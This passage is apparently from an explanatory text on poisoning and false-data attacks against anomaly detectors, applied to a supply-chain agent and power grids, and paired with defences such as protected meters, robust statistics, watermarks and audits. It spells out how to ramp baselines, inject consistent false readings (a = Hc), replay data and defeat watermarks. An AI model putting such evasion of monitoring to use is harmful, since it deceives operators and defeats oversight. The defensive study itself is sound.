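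After four weeks at 1,000 units, the clerk can enter 1,400 without a review. The average becomes (3 × 1,000 + 1,400) / 4 = 1,100, so the next limit is 1.4 × 1,100 = 1,540. He continues in the same way:

| Week | Average of the previous four weeks | Largest order without review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 1,540 |
| 3 | 1,235 | 1,729 |
| 4 | 1,417 | 1,984 |

The reported orders have almost doubled in four weeks, and the clerk has added 2,653 units. CUSUM with a fixed baseline would have limited him to 700 units. The rule also has no upper limit, so the largest order that avoids review keeps growing by about 15% a week. In the fifth week it would be 2,328 units, and only a fixed maximum, such as the 2,000 units suggested earlier, would block it.

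Keeping flagged values out of the baseline doesn't help here, because the rule flags none of the attacker's values. A reviewer who looked only at the orders might also mistake them for orders for a popular new product.

Till sales would expose the ramp at once. If customers still buy about 1,000 units a week and the stores plan no change in stock, the residual in the balance check is 400 in the first week and 984 in the fourth, against a threshold of 180. To avoid detection, the clerk would have to falsify the sales as well as the orders. But the balance check must not adapt to recent data either, or it may stop raising alarms during a long attack, as Abshari and colleagues' detector did.

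### Poisoned network traffic

Poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a detector learns from. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied it on a detector for large computer networks. The detector measures the traffic on every link and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that explain most of the variation. It raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit these patterns.

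An attacker who plans to flood a target can first send irregular extra traffic along the same route for some time. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most, so the extra variation pulls one of these directions towards that route. The flood then fits the pattern PCA has learned and leaves only a small residual.

The group's early results, published in 2008, show that this attack needs little extra traffic. The detector missed 4% of floods after learning from clean data. An average of 4% more traffic on the affected links doubled that share, and 10% more raised it to 24%. In the slowest version, which the researchers called a "boiling frog" attack, the attacker increased the extra traffic by only 5% from week to week and had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks. Having the detector use more patterns did not solve the problem.

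Rubinstein and colleagues propose a replacement that still relies on patterns but finds them with robust statistics, which a few extreme values can't move far. Ordinary PCA maximises the variance, which squares each deviation and so gives large ones a lot of weight. The robust version instead uses a measure of spread based on medians. Under moderate poisoning, the original detector came close to guessing at random, while the robust one kept a much better balance between missed floods and false alarms.

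The replenishment agent can use the same idea by replacing its average with a median. In a seven-week window, up to three false orders of 1,500 units leave the median near 1,000. But the clerk controls every order in the feed, and once four of the seven are false, the median is one of his numbers. If the agent flags orders more than 40% above the median, he could enter 1,400 for four weeks and 1,960 in the fifth without being flagged.

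The median therefore delays a persistent clerk but doesn't stop him. The network attacker was in a weaker position, because his extra traffic was always mixed with a much larger amount of ordinary traffic that he didn't control.

### How far an attacker can shift a detector

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses an attack on a detector that takes the average of past data as its centre and flags any point more than a distance r away. The detector updates the centre using the points it accepts. The attacker always knows where the centre is and wants to move it until some harmful point falls within r.

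The attacker's best strategy is to always add points exactly at the edge of the accepted range, in the direction they want to move the baseline. How far the baseline moves depends on how the detector retains old data.

If the detector keeps all its data and starts with n points, then i false points can move the centre by at most

r × ln(1 + i/n).

Each new point moves the centre less as the data accumulate. Moving the centre by r takes about 1.7n false points, and moving it by 3r takes about 19n.

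If the detector instead moves its centre 1/n of the way towards each new point, as exponential smoothing does, the shift is

r × i/n.

The attacker can now move the baseline at a constant rate indefinitely. Suppose the agent's baseline moves a tenth of the way towards each week's order, and the threshold is 300 units above the baseline. The clerk can then raise the baseline by 30 units a week, or 1,560 units in a year. If the baseline kept all its data and started from ten weeks of orders, he could raise it by only about 550 units in a year, but it would also take years to adjust to a real change in demand.

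Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the old point most similar to the new one, which preserves the variety in the data, but the attacker still advanced at a steady speed. On real web traffic, with 250 starting points, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of them to hide any of 20 kinds of attack.

The outlook is much better for the defender if the attacker supplies only a fraction ν of the data. Each false point pushes the centre outwards by r/n, while each genuine point pulls it back, on average by 1/n of the distance D × r that it has already moved. Progress stops when the two balance:

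ν = (1 − ν) × D, so D = ν / (1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the centre by only about 5% of r on average, however long the attack continues. Controlling 20% of the data lets the attacker move it by a quarter of r, and controlling half lets the attacker move it by r.

This result assumes that the detector accepts all the genuine data. If the centre moves far enough, the detector starts to reject some of that data, so the genuine data pulls the centre back less strongly. Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false alarm rate and, if it exceeds a limit, returning to a safe earlier state and pausing learning for a while. With a limit of 0.5%, an attacker who controls 5% of the data could shift the centre by at most about 6% of r.

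The calculated share of web traffic an attacker would need ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% across the 20 kinds of attack. In a simulation of one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Generating this much traffic would be expensive on a busy website, but a small site would have less protection because the same share amounts to less traffic.

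The clerk who controls the whole order feed supplies all the data for its baseline, so ν is 1 and the bound disappears. The distributor can lower ν by sharing one baseline among similar stores. If 20 stores of about the same size each report their own orders, and the clerk can alter only one store's reports, he supplies about 5% of the data. This fails if a shared ordering system lets him change all 20 stores' reports.

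### Replacing a frozen baseline

Freezing the baseline prevents this kind of ramp between reviews, but someone has to update it occasionally, and the clerk can exploit those updates too. Suppose a planner replaces the baseline every 13 weeks with the average of the reported orders and restarts CUSUM from zero. In the first quarter the clerk can add 5 + 13 × 0.5 = 11.5 standard deviations, or 1,150 units. The planner then adopts that quarter's average, about 1,088 units, as the new baseline.

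The clerk repeats this each quarter. After a year the baseline is about 1,354 units and he has added 11,500 units in total, whereas he would have added 3,100 if the planner had kept the original baseline. Growth of 9% in a quarter is common enough that no step looks alarming. Before accepting a new baseline, the planner should compare it with till sales over the same quarter. If the stores sold 13,000 units, ordered 14,150 and hold no more stock than before, the higher baseline is wrong.

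## Attacks that keep all the visible data consistent

The balance check exposes the clerk's false orders because he can change the order feed but not the till data. Suppose he also gets a login to the till system. In a week when the stores ordered 1,000 units and sold 1,010, he adds 500 to both figures:

| | No attack | Orders changed | Orders and sales changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in feed | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
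| Till sales in feed | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,510 |
| Residual | −10 | 490 | −10 |

If an attacker changes both feeds, the residual is the same as without an attack. The history check still raises an alarm, but a planner who reviews it will probably see till sales of 1,510, assume there is a promotion and approve the order.

The second balance, between deliveries, sales and counted stock, makes the clerk's work harder. If the stores received 1,000 units and seem to have sold 1,510, their stock should have fallen by 510, but the count shows a fall of only 10. The clerk also has to add 500 units to the delivery records or take 500 off the stock count. If he can change every feed the balances use, he can always find false numbers that satisfy all the balances.

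### Shifting the estimate without changing the residual

Liu, Ning and Reiter proved a general version of this result in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009). They studied the test grid operators use, in which a program estimates the state x̂ from the readings z and raises an alarm if the residuals z − Hx̂ are too large.

Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimated state by c, a list with one number for each unknown. They add

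a = Hc

to the readings. These are the changes that the readings would show if the true state had moved by c. The new estimate is

(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀHc = x̂ + c,

so the estimate moves by exactly c. The new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

the same as before. The test therefore raises an alarm after the attack only if it would have raised one anyway, whatever the threshold and however large c is.

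In the earlier example with three substations, a single false reading on the line from B to C set off the alarm. An attacker who shifts the angle at C by 20 instead changes two readings (in megawatts):

| Line | True flow | Added | False reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| A to C | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| B to C | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The false readings are all consistent with one another. If the line from A to C can carry only 90 megawatts, an agent balancing this grid would reroute power to relieve an overload that doesn't exist. An attacker could also subtract 20 to hide a real overload.

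The clerk's attack has the same form. His unknowns are sales and the planned change in stock, and orders are their sum. Raising either one by 500 also raises orders by 500, so he can hide a false order by adding the same amount to the stock plan.

The attacker needs to know H, which describes the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. They also need write access to every meter whose reading has to change, and must change those readings together. They don't need to know the current state, the threshold or the true readings, because Hc depends on none of them.

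How many meters they need depends on the number of readings m and unknowns n. Each meter that the attacker can't change adds one condition, namely that c must leave its reading alone. With at most n − 1 such conditions on n unknowns, some nonzero c always satisfies them all. An attacker who controls any

m − n + 1

meters can therefore always find an undetectable attack, though perhaps not the one they most want. With three readings and two unknowns, any two meters are enough. The fourth meter suggested earlier, which measures the total power leaving A, raises this to three.

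For a linear model with 700 readings and 235 unknowns, the formula gives 466 meters, but a well-chosen set can be much smaller because most readings depend on only a few unknowns. To shift the angle at one substation with three lines, the attacker has to change the flow readings on those lines (six, if there is a meter at each end) and the readings of power entering or leaving the grid at that substation and its three neighbours. The total is at most ten meters, even in a grid with thousands of them.

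### Alternating-current grids

The linear model is an approximation. In a real alternating-current grid, the readings depend on products of voltages and on sines and cosines of angles, so operators use a nonlinear function h in place of H. An exact attack adds

a = h(x + c) − h(x).

This depends on the current state x, so the attacker now has to know or estimate x. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026), a survey of attacks on grid measurements, points out that outsiders would have difficulty obtaining the same estimate as the operator.

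If they do obtain it, the attack works as well as in the linear model. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, simulated it on two standard test grids with 14 and 118 buses, the points where lines meet. In the smaller grid, with 72 readings and 27 unknowns, the attack shifted one angle by 4 degrees. The sum of squared residuals was 43.6 with and without the attack, below the alarm threshold of about 70. In the larger grid, with 700 readings and 235 unknowns, the sum stayed at 417, below the threshold of 539.

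An attacker who relies on the linear approximation does worse. On the 14-bus grid, the nonlinear test flagged such attacks unless the attacker knew somewhere between half and all of the grid's layout. In a separate test with the linear model, an attacker with partial knowledge was easier to detect than one who changed a single line's reading, because the attacker with partial knowledge altered many readings without making them agree.

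### Attackers who learn the grid from its data

Past readings can replace some of this knowledge. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, studied an attacker who knows the general equations of alternating-current power but not the properties of any line. The attacker trains a neural network on 1,440 sets of past readings to compress each set into a few numbers that act as the state, and to reconstruct the readings from those numbers. The attacker then shifts the numbers, calculates how the reconstructed readings change, and adds the same changes to the live readings.

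Xiao and Weng tried this on six simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses. They set the residual test to pass about 95% of normal readings. It passed 97.0% of false readings with the smallest shift they tried, 95.1% with a shift ten times as large, and 92.4% with one 30 times as large. Even the largest shift therefore raised alarms only about one and a half times as often as normal data.

The attack passed less often when the attacker had fewer past readings. On the 14-bus grid, the share that passed fell sharply once the attacker could change fewer than a certain number of meters. Xiao and Weng's proof that the attack passes as often as normal data assumes a network that reconstructs the readings perfectly. The lower pass rates show the effect of imperfect reconstruction.

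Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, claim that an attacker can evade detection without a map of the grid and with access to only some of its sensors, as few as a tenth. On a simulated 300-bus grid, the false data passed the standard residual tests more than four times out of five on average while noticeably distorting the operator's estimate of demand. The attack is less stealthy than that rate suggests, because an operator repeats the tests with every new set of readings. If each set had an independent one-in-six chance of raising an alarm, the first alarm would come after about six sets on average.

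### Data with too little noise

Attackers who generate meter readings with a neural network can expose the attack by making the readings too regular. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average reading for given conditions but not the meters' random noise, which nothing in its input predicts. The generated readings therefore fit the grid's equations better than real ones do.

The standard test raises an alarm only when residuals are too large, so it misses attacks that make them unusually small. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) adds a lower threshold and tries the modified test on three published attacks that replace all the readings with generated ones. One attack predicts the full set of readings from a few of them. Another compresses and reconstructs the readings with an autoencoder. The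 third combines an autoencoder with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce data that another can't tell from real data.

| Attack | Standard test, 14 buses | With lower threshold, 14 buses | Standard test, 118 buses | With lower threshold, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from a few readings | 3% | 93% | 4% | 99% |
| Autoencoder | 1% | 89% | 5% | 99% |
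| Autoencoder with GAN | 5% | 92% | 2% | 99% |

Both tests flagged about 4% of normal data. If the estimator ran once a minute, that would be nearly 60 false alarms a day, so an operator would want stricter thresholds. The 118-bus results suggest that somewhat stricter thresholds could still catch attacks, because the median sum of squared residuals, scaled by the meters' normal noise, was 355 for normal data and between 8 and 16 for the attacks.

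The test did less well when the noise didn't follow a normal distribution or when errors in different meters were correlated, catching 70% to 88% of the autoencoder attacks on the 14-bus grid. Stopping the training early, while the generated readings were still rough, didn't help the attacker much. Once training had run long enough for the attacks to pass the standard test, the test with both thresholds still caught at least 73% of them.

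Liu and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the lower threshold. Such an attacker could measure the noise in past data and add similar noise to the generated readings. The original attack of adding Hc does not need added noise, because it keeps the noise of the live readings and leaves the residuals unchanged. Xiao and Weng's attack also adds its changes to live readings, so a lower threshold would probably be much less effective against it.

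### Small shifts and slow ones

Some changes in a grid's state barely affect the readings. If only a weak line connects a substation to the rest of the grid, the voltage angle there can change a lot while the power on the line changes little. At such a point, an attacker can cause a large error in the estimated state by altering the readings about as much as normal noise does.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*, built a detector for these attacks. It finds the main patterns in a record of readings, removes them and raises an alarm if too much is left over. To prepare the data, it divides each complete set of readings by its overall size and subtracts the average set, which preserves the physical relations between meters. Engineers often rescale each meter separately so that all have the same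 spread, which distorts those relations.

In simulations of grids with 14 to 118 buses, the attack shifted the estimated state by more than 5% without triggering the residual test. The new detector responded clearly during the attack on every grid, while four machine-learning detectors missed it on some grids or raised false alarms. The new detector worked with noise of up to about 1% of the grid's reference power, twice the level in the main tests. With noise of about 8% or more, an attacker could shift the state of the 14-bus grid by 5% undetected.

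The argument for this detector assumes that the attacker has to estimate H from noisy records and gets it slightly wrong, so a small part of the attack doesn't fit the grid's normal patterns. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so four times as much data halves it. If the attacker knew H exactly, all of Hc would fit those patterns, and the detector would have nothing left over to measure.

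Hoque and colleagues tried to catch exact attacks by checking whether the estimated state itself was unusual. One test forecasts an angle from its recent values and applies CUSUM to the forecast errors. The other finds the few patterns in which the angles and voltages normally vary together and measures how far the estimate departs from them. A false shift in one angle usually breaks these patterns even when it satisfies every equation of the grid.

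The table shows the share of attacks that each test caught when the attacker increased the false angle a little at every time step:

| Increase per step | Forecast test, 14 buses | Pattern test, 14 buses | Forecast test, 118 buses | Pattern test, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The forecast test missed slow attacks because the forecast adapted to them, as the learning baselines in earlier sections did. The pattern test depends on how far the angle has moved in total, not how quickly. On the 14-bus grid, it began to respond once the false shift reached about 0.36 degrees, so moving slowly gains the attacker little beyond that point. On the 118-bus grid, it caught only about half of the slowest attacks within the 40 steps of each trial. The researchers haven't yet established why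 it did worse there.

The tests were set to raise a false alarm in about 5% of normal trials, or once in 800 steps for trials of 40 steps. The demand data was artificial, and real demand may vary in more ways. An attacker can also defeat the pattern test by shifting many angles at once in a normal pattern. The clerk could similarly imitate a heat wave by raising orders and sales of every cold drink in every store. He would need access to many more records, but no single product would stand out.

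### Replaying old data

An attacker who can't calculate consistent false readings can use a replay attack, recording data from normal operation and sending it again while disturbing the system. The recorded values were once true, so they satisfy every balance and have the right amount of noise. The attacker doesn't need to know H or how the detector works.

Stuxnet, a self-spreading program discovered in 2010, is the best-known case. According to El Mrabet and Ranganathan, it infected at least 14 industrial sites in Iran, including a uranium enrichment plant. Ralph Langner, a German security analyst who reverse-engineered its code, describes an early version in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). This version recorded 21 seconds of normal readings from the plant's centrifuge protection system, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves, which raised the pressure inside the centrifuges.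 The operators and the protection system received normal readings throughout.

A clerk could hide theft from an agent by replaying old records. Suppose he and a driver take 200 units a week from a distributor's warehouse and send the agent last month's stock, delivery and sales records in place of the current ones. The old records balance, so the agent finds nothing wrong until the warehouse can't fill an order.

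Replays have weaknesses. A 21-second loop repeats the same noise exactly, which real sensors almost never do, so a program that searched for identical stretches would find it. Old data may also not fit present conditions. Last month's sales won't reflect this week's public holiday, and replayed readings don't respond when a controller makes small random changes to the process. If the attacker replays readings from only some of the sensors, they may be inconsistent with the live ones.

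Replayed messages can also disturb network traffic. Hoque and colleagues tested a detector on recorded traffic from electrical substations. The detector used only information such as the number, size and type of messages, not the values inside them. It flagged 87% of the two-minute periods with a replay attack, but only 11% of those in which an attacker changed values. It also flagged 2.4% of normal periods, or about six in an eight-hour shift. A program like Stuxnet, which runs inside the controller, might not disturb the traffic.

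None of Blakely's detectors caught a replay, but *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) shows that replay can fail. The detectors in this study were autoencoders for water systems, which raise an alarm when they reproduce new readings badly. Replay failed against them unless the attacker controlled at least about 95% of the readings. With fewer, it raised more alarms than the unconcealed attack, because the replayed values didn't match the live ones.

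### Hiding from learned detectors

The same researchers then designed two kinds of attack that need fewer sensors. In the first, the attacker has a copy of the detector and adjusts the readings until the detector stops raising alarms. The second needs no knowledge of the detector. The attacker trains a neural network on normal data and uses it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. At WADI, the water distribution plant described earlier, changing the readings of just 4 of 82 sensors reduced the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. The second kind of attack also worked on other types of neural network.

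Four sensors can be enough because a learned detector checks only the relations it picked up from its training data. *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems against Generic Concealment Attacks* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2022) examines which relations these are in six detectors that learn from data without any description of the plant. A detector might check whether each sensor changes normally over time, whether different sensors agree at the same moment, or whether the values have their usual distribution. Erba and Tippenhauer built simple attacks that each broke one kind of consistency, without using any knowledge of the plant or the detector.

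Every detector was vulnerable to at least one of these simple attacks, which worked better on it than the earlier, more elaborate ones. An operator could test a detector the same way before an attacker does, for example by pairing one week's order feed with another week's till data. If the detector raises no alarm, it isn't comparing orders with sales, however good its published scores are. A written balance check would fill that gap.

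### Manipulating the facts instead of the data

All these attacks falsify some reported value, but an attacker can also change the facts and let the sensors report them correctly. Suppose a manufacturer wants to get rid of 1,600 units of a product it is about to discontinue, so it sends people to buy 100 extra units in the stores. If orders grow as in the earlier example of the bullwhip effect, this rise of 100 in weekly sales leads the stores to order 400 more units and the distributor to buy 1,600 more. The manufacturer spends $1,500 on the 100 units at $15 each, and the distributor pays $16,000, at a wholesale price of $10 each, for goods that few customers want.

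Every record in this example is correct, so the agent's input wasn't corrupted by the definition used here. Customers bought 1,100 units, the stores ordered 1,400 and the balances add up. Checking more sources wouldn't help, because they would all confirm the same sales. The agent's mistake was to take the purchases as a sign of lasting demand.

Avraham Eisenberg, an American trader, did something similar at Mango Markets in October 2022. Mango was an automated exchange on a blockchain where users could borrow against their holdings, including unrealised profits. Its own token, MNGO, traded at about 4 cents in a small market. Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two accounts. The first account then sold the second a set of contracts whose value would rise and fall with the price of 483 million MNGO. Neither account had a profit yet, and one could gain only what the other lost.

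He then bought large amounts of MNGO on the exchanges that supplied Mango's price feed. The price rose more than tenfold in less than an hour. At 50 cents, the account that had bought the contracts would have had a profit of about $222 million (483 million × $0.46). He borrowed against this profit and withdrew about $110 million in other assets, most of what Mango's users had deposited. When he stopped buying, the price collapsed and the profit that secured the loans disappeared.

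The price feed had worked correctly. Unlike the outdated price at Venus, Mango's price was current and came from real trades on several exchanges, so taking a median would not have helped. Eisenberg said publicly that he had made "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed". He later returned about $67 million under an agreement that Mango's token holders had approved.

In April 2024, a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, but the judge overturned all three verdicts in May 2025. He threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, without deciding whether the trades were illegal manipulation. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence didn't show that he had made a false statement to Mango.

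### Making manipulation more expensive

Checks on the data can make this kind of attack more expensive, but they can't stop it. Suppose Mango had used an average price over 30 minutes. To raise the average from 4 to 50 cents, Eisenberg would have had to keep the price at 50 cents for the whole half hour, or push it to nearly $14 for one minute. Meanwhile, anyone who owned MNGO could have sold it to him at the inflated price. A rule that blocked new loans after a sudden jump would also have forced him to raise the price slowly and keep it high for longer.

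The distributor and the stores can make this attack more expensive for the manufacturer by forecasting from a 12-week average instead of the latest week. If each keeps three weeks of stock, 100 extra sales lead the stores to order 125 more units and the distributor to order about 156 more. To sell 1,600 extra units, the manufacturer would then need people to buy about 1,024 units in the stores. This would cost over $15,000 instead of $1,500, leaving almost nothing of the $16,000.

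Attackers with more money can still afford such costs if the reward is large enough, so limiting the reward also helps. If Mango had lent at most $5 million against positions in MNGO, Eisenberg could have taken no more than that, however high he pushed the price. He would have given up the money in his two accounts and lost more on the tokens he had bought at inflated prices. To set such a limit, a lender has to estimate the cost of moving the price. For a token that few people trade, the limit may have to be very low.

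## Checks that an attacker cannot reach or predict

Even when a clerk can make all his false figures agree, the distributor can still keep a few records that the clerk can't access, or check the data in ways the clerk can't predict.

### One trusted stock count

Suppose the clerk can change the order feed and the till data, and adds 500 units to both. An outside firm counts the stores' stock each week and sends the results directly to the agent, so he can't alter them. The last row of the table should be close to zero:

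| | No attack | Orders and sales changed | Deliveries changed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in feed | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Till sales in feed | 1,010 | 1,510 | 1,510 |
| Deliveries in feed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Change in stock (trusted count) | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Deliveries − sales − change in stock | 0 | −500 | 0 |

In the earlier example, the count shows that the reported orders and sales are false, unless the clerk can also change the delivery records. If the clerk can change those too, the count is about equally consistent with stores having received and sold 1,000 units or 1,500.

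A second trusted figure, such as a count of the units loaded onto the trucks, solves this. If 1,000 units went out and stock fell by 10, the stores sold 1,010. The clerk could still hide a false order by raising the planned change in stock, so the distributor has to protect the plan as well. The distributor then has three protected figures for three unknowns (sales, the actual change in stock and the planned change).

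### Which meters to protect

Grid operators face the same choice with far more readings. In *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, Bi and Zhang (2013) prove that protecting a set of meters prevents undetectable changes to an unknown quantity if and only if the readings from those meters alone determine that quantity.

The reason follows from the attack a = Hc described earlier. The attacker can't change a protected reading, so c must satisfy

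H_P c = 0,

where H_P contains only the rows of H that belong to protected meters. If those readings determine the whole state, the only solution is c = 0, which is no attack. If they don't, at least two states produce the same protected readings, and the attacker can use the difference between them as c.

In the earlier grid of three substations, protecting only the meter from A to B secures the angle at B, but the attacker can still shift the angle at C by changing the other two meters. Protecting any two of the three meters secures both angles.

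*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that, in the linear model, an operator can detect these attacks if and only if the protected meters include a "basic" set, which has as many meters as there are unknowns. With 700 readings and 235 unknowns, the operator would have to protect 235 meters. That leaves the attacker 465, one fewer than the number that always makes an undetectable attack possible. The paper also considers verifying some of the unknowns independently.

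The protected meters must also be in the right places. Suppose a line connects a fourth substation, D, to C, so that there are three unknown angles. Protecting the meters on all three lines between A, B and C would leave the angle at D exposed, because the third meter's reading can be calculated from the other two. If all the meters measure flows on lines, the lines with protected meters have to connect every substation to the reference.

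Guards, cameras and tamper-proof communication can protect a meter, but a large grid may need several hundred protected meters. Bi and Zhang therefore look for the cheapest way to secure the most important substations first and add others later. Finding the cheapest set is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every grid. Their exact method may take days on a grid with 300 buses, while an approximate one finds a nearly optimal set in seconds.

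### Recovering the state when some sensors lie

Protection requires the operator to know which sources are safe. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, assume only a limit on how many sensors an attacker controls. Their basic model is

x(t+1) = A x(t) and y(t) = C x(t) + e(t).

Here x is the state, A describes how it changes from one step to the next, y contains the readings of p sensors, and C describes how the readings depend on the state. The attacker's changes are in e, which is zero for uncompromised sensors and can be any size for the others.

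An agent can recover the state despite attacks on any q sensors if and only if the state stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed. "Observable" means that the remaining sensors' readings over several steps determine the state.

The number is 2q because the agent doesn't know which sensors are corrupted. Suppose two different states would produce different readings on only 2q sensors. If the first state is true, an attacker who controls half of those sensors can make the data look like a mixture of the two states' readings. If the second state is true, an attacker who controls the other half can produce the same mixture, so the agent can't tell the two cases apart. For sensors that all measure one quantity, the condition reduces to the 2q + 1 sources that a median needs.

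Readings over time can replace some sensors, but not all. Suppose a warehouse's stock falls by the same unknown amount each week. Two readings from a shelf sensor, which measures the stock level, give both the level and the weekly change. A flow meter at the door gives only the change. Three shelf sensors can therefore tolerate an attack on one of them, but two shelf sensors and a flow meter can't, because the flow meter alone can't determine the level. If one shelf sensor shows 700 units and the other 1,000, and both fall by 50 a week, the flow meter's reading is consistent with both and can't reveal which is wrong.

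Detecting an attack takes fewer sensors than correcting it. The state only has to stay observable when any q sensors are removed, so two shelf sensors are enough to show that one is wrong.

No system can correct attacks on half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems, in the mathematical sense, can correct attacks on any smaller number, such as two out of five. The warehouse with two shelf sensors and a flow meter is an exception, and a real plant could be one too. Checking whether a plant is an exception is difficult, because in the worst case a program has to examine every subset of the sensors, and 30 sensors have about a billion subsets.

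Recovering the state is also hard, because the best method searches for the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain all the readings, and that search is NP-hard. A faster method chooses the state that minimises the total size of the discrepancies with the readings, though it may correct fewer attacks. When the readings are several records of a single quantity, the faster method gives their median.

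These results assume a known linear model, no measurement noise and an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout. With noisy data, an attacker could still shift the estimate a little.

### A secret signal in the agent's actions

Protected sources and extra sensors cost money. An agent that controls something can also test whether its actions change the data it receives. This works against replay attacks, since data recorded earlier can't reflect the agent's latest action.

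An agent may not notice a replay without such a test, because it calculates its actions from the data it receives. Suppose the clerk and the driver from the earlier example steal from the warehouse and send the agent last month's records. The agent soon orders the same quantities as last month, and the old delivery records match those orders. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) describes the equivalent result for control systems. The standard test on residuals is useless against a replay if the effect of the starting conditions dies out, but if that effect grows, the test exposes any replay that lasts long enough.

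Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy in 2009, which Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2015) present in *Physical Authentication of Control Systems*. The controller adds a small secret random signal, or physical watermark, to each command:

u(t) = u*(t) + Δu(t).

Here u* is the command the controller would normally send, and Δu is a new random number with a mean of zero. The detector receives Δu and includes its expected effect in its prediction. Live readings contain that effect, while replayed ones contain the effect of an old watermark.

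Suppose the agent adds a random amount with a standard deviation of s units to each weekly purchase. The goods received normally differ from the order by about σ = 20 units, because of damage and short deliveries. In a replay, the residual also includes the old random amount minus the new one, so its variance rises from σ² to

σ² + 2s².

The agent divides each residual by σ, squares it and adds up the results over ten weeks. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, the sum averages 10 with uncorrupted data and exceeds 23.2, the threshold used in the table, in 1% of ten-week periods. The last column assumes that the agent's safety stock is proportional to the combined effect of the watermark and the usual forecast error of 100 units.

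| Watermark s | Average sum during a replay | Chance of an alarm after ten weeks | Extra safety stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 15 | 12% | 0.5% |
| 20 units | 30 | 65% | 2% |
| 40 units | 90 | 99% | 8% |

A stronger watermark detects replays sooner but makes the agent's decisions worse even when nobody is attacking. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) optimises the trade-off between control performance and detection. Its detector uses the Neyman-Pearson test, which gives the best chance of detection for a fixed false alarm rate. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) designs the controller and the watermark together and chooses which commands should carry the signal. Ahmed et al. (2022), in *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks in a CPS*, tried watermarking at WADI, the water distribution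 plant described earlier, and report having to solve several practical problems.

A watermark has to stay secret. If the clerk can read the agent's purchase orders, he can work out how much this week's order differs from last month's and adjust the old delivery record by that amount.

Attackers can also avoid the test by altering live data. The thieves could send the current stock records with the stolen units added back. Those records would still reflect the agent's random purchases, so the watermark would not reveal the tampering. The grid attack that adds Hc to live readings would pass the test for the same reason.

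This watermark can't test the order feed, because the distributor's purchase of 20 extra units doesn't affect how much stores order. The agent could vary the prices it offers to stores and check whether orders respond, but the response might be weak and slow, and the stores might object.

Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues also discuss a "moving target" method for catching attackers who know how a system works. The defender changes the system's own dynamics. On a grid, this could mean altering a line's electrical properties, which changes H. An attacker still using the old H would then produce readings that don't quite agree.

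The change has to be large enough for an attack to push the residual above the threshold. Suppose the operator of the three-substation grid secretly changes the line from A to C so that a given angle difference produces 20% more flow. The earlier attack, which adds 20 megawatts to two readings, would leave a residual of about 2 without noise, which is well below the threshold of 6. An attack three times as large would bring the residual roughly to the threshold.

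### Random audits

An operator who can't protect every record can check a random sample against a source the attacker can't change. Let q now stand for the share of records that are corrupted. If an auditor picks m records independently and checks each one correctly, the chance of finding at least one corrupted record is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

If the clerk has altered 5% of the distributor's 10,000 product orders in a week, 60 audits have a 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95% chance of finding at least one false order. At 15 minutes each, these audits take 15 hours. A distributor with a million products would also need 60 audits, because the chance depends on the share of orders that are false, not the total number.

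Random audits are much weaker against rare corruption. If a fraction q of orders is false, a 95% chance of detecting at least one takes about 3/q audits, or 300 when q is 1%. If the clerk alters only one of the 10,000 orders each week, 60 audits a week have a 0.6% chance of finding it in a given week and about a 27% chance of finding at least one altered order over a year.

The auditor can improve these odds by choosing orders with probability proportional to their value, so the clerk can lower his risk only by stealing less. If the false order accounts for 1% of the week's spending, 60 audits have a 45% chance of including it. If the clerk repeats it every week for four weeks, the chance of catching at least one of the false orders rises to 91%.

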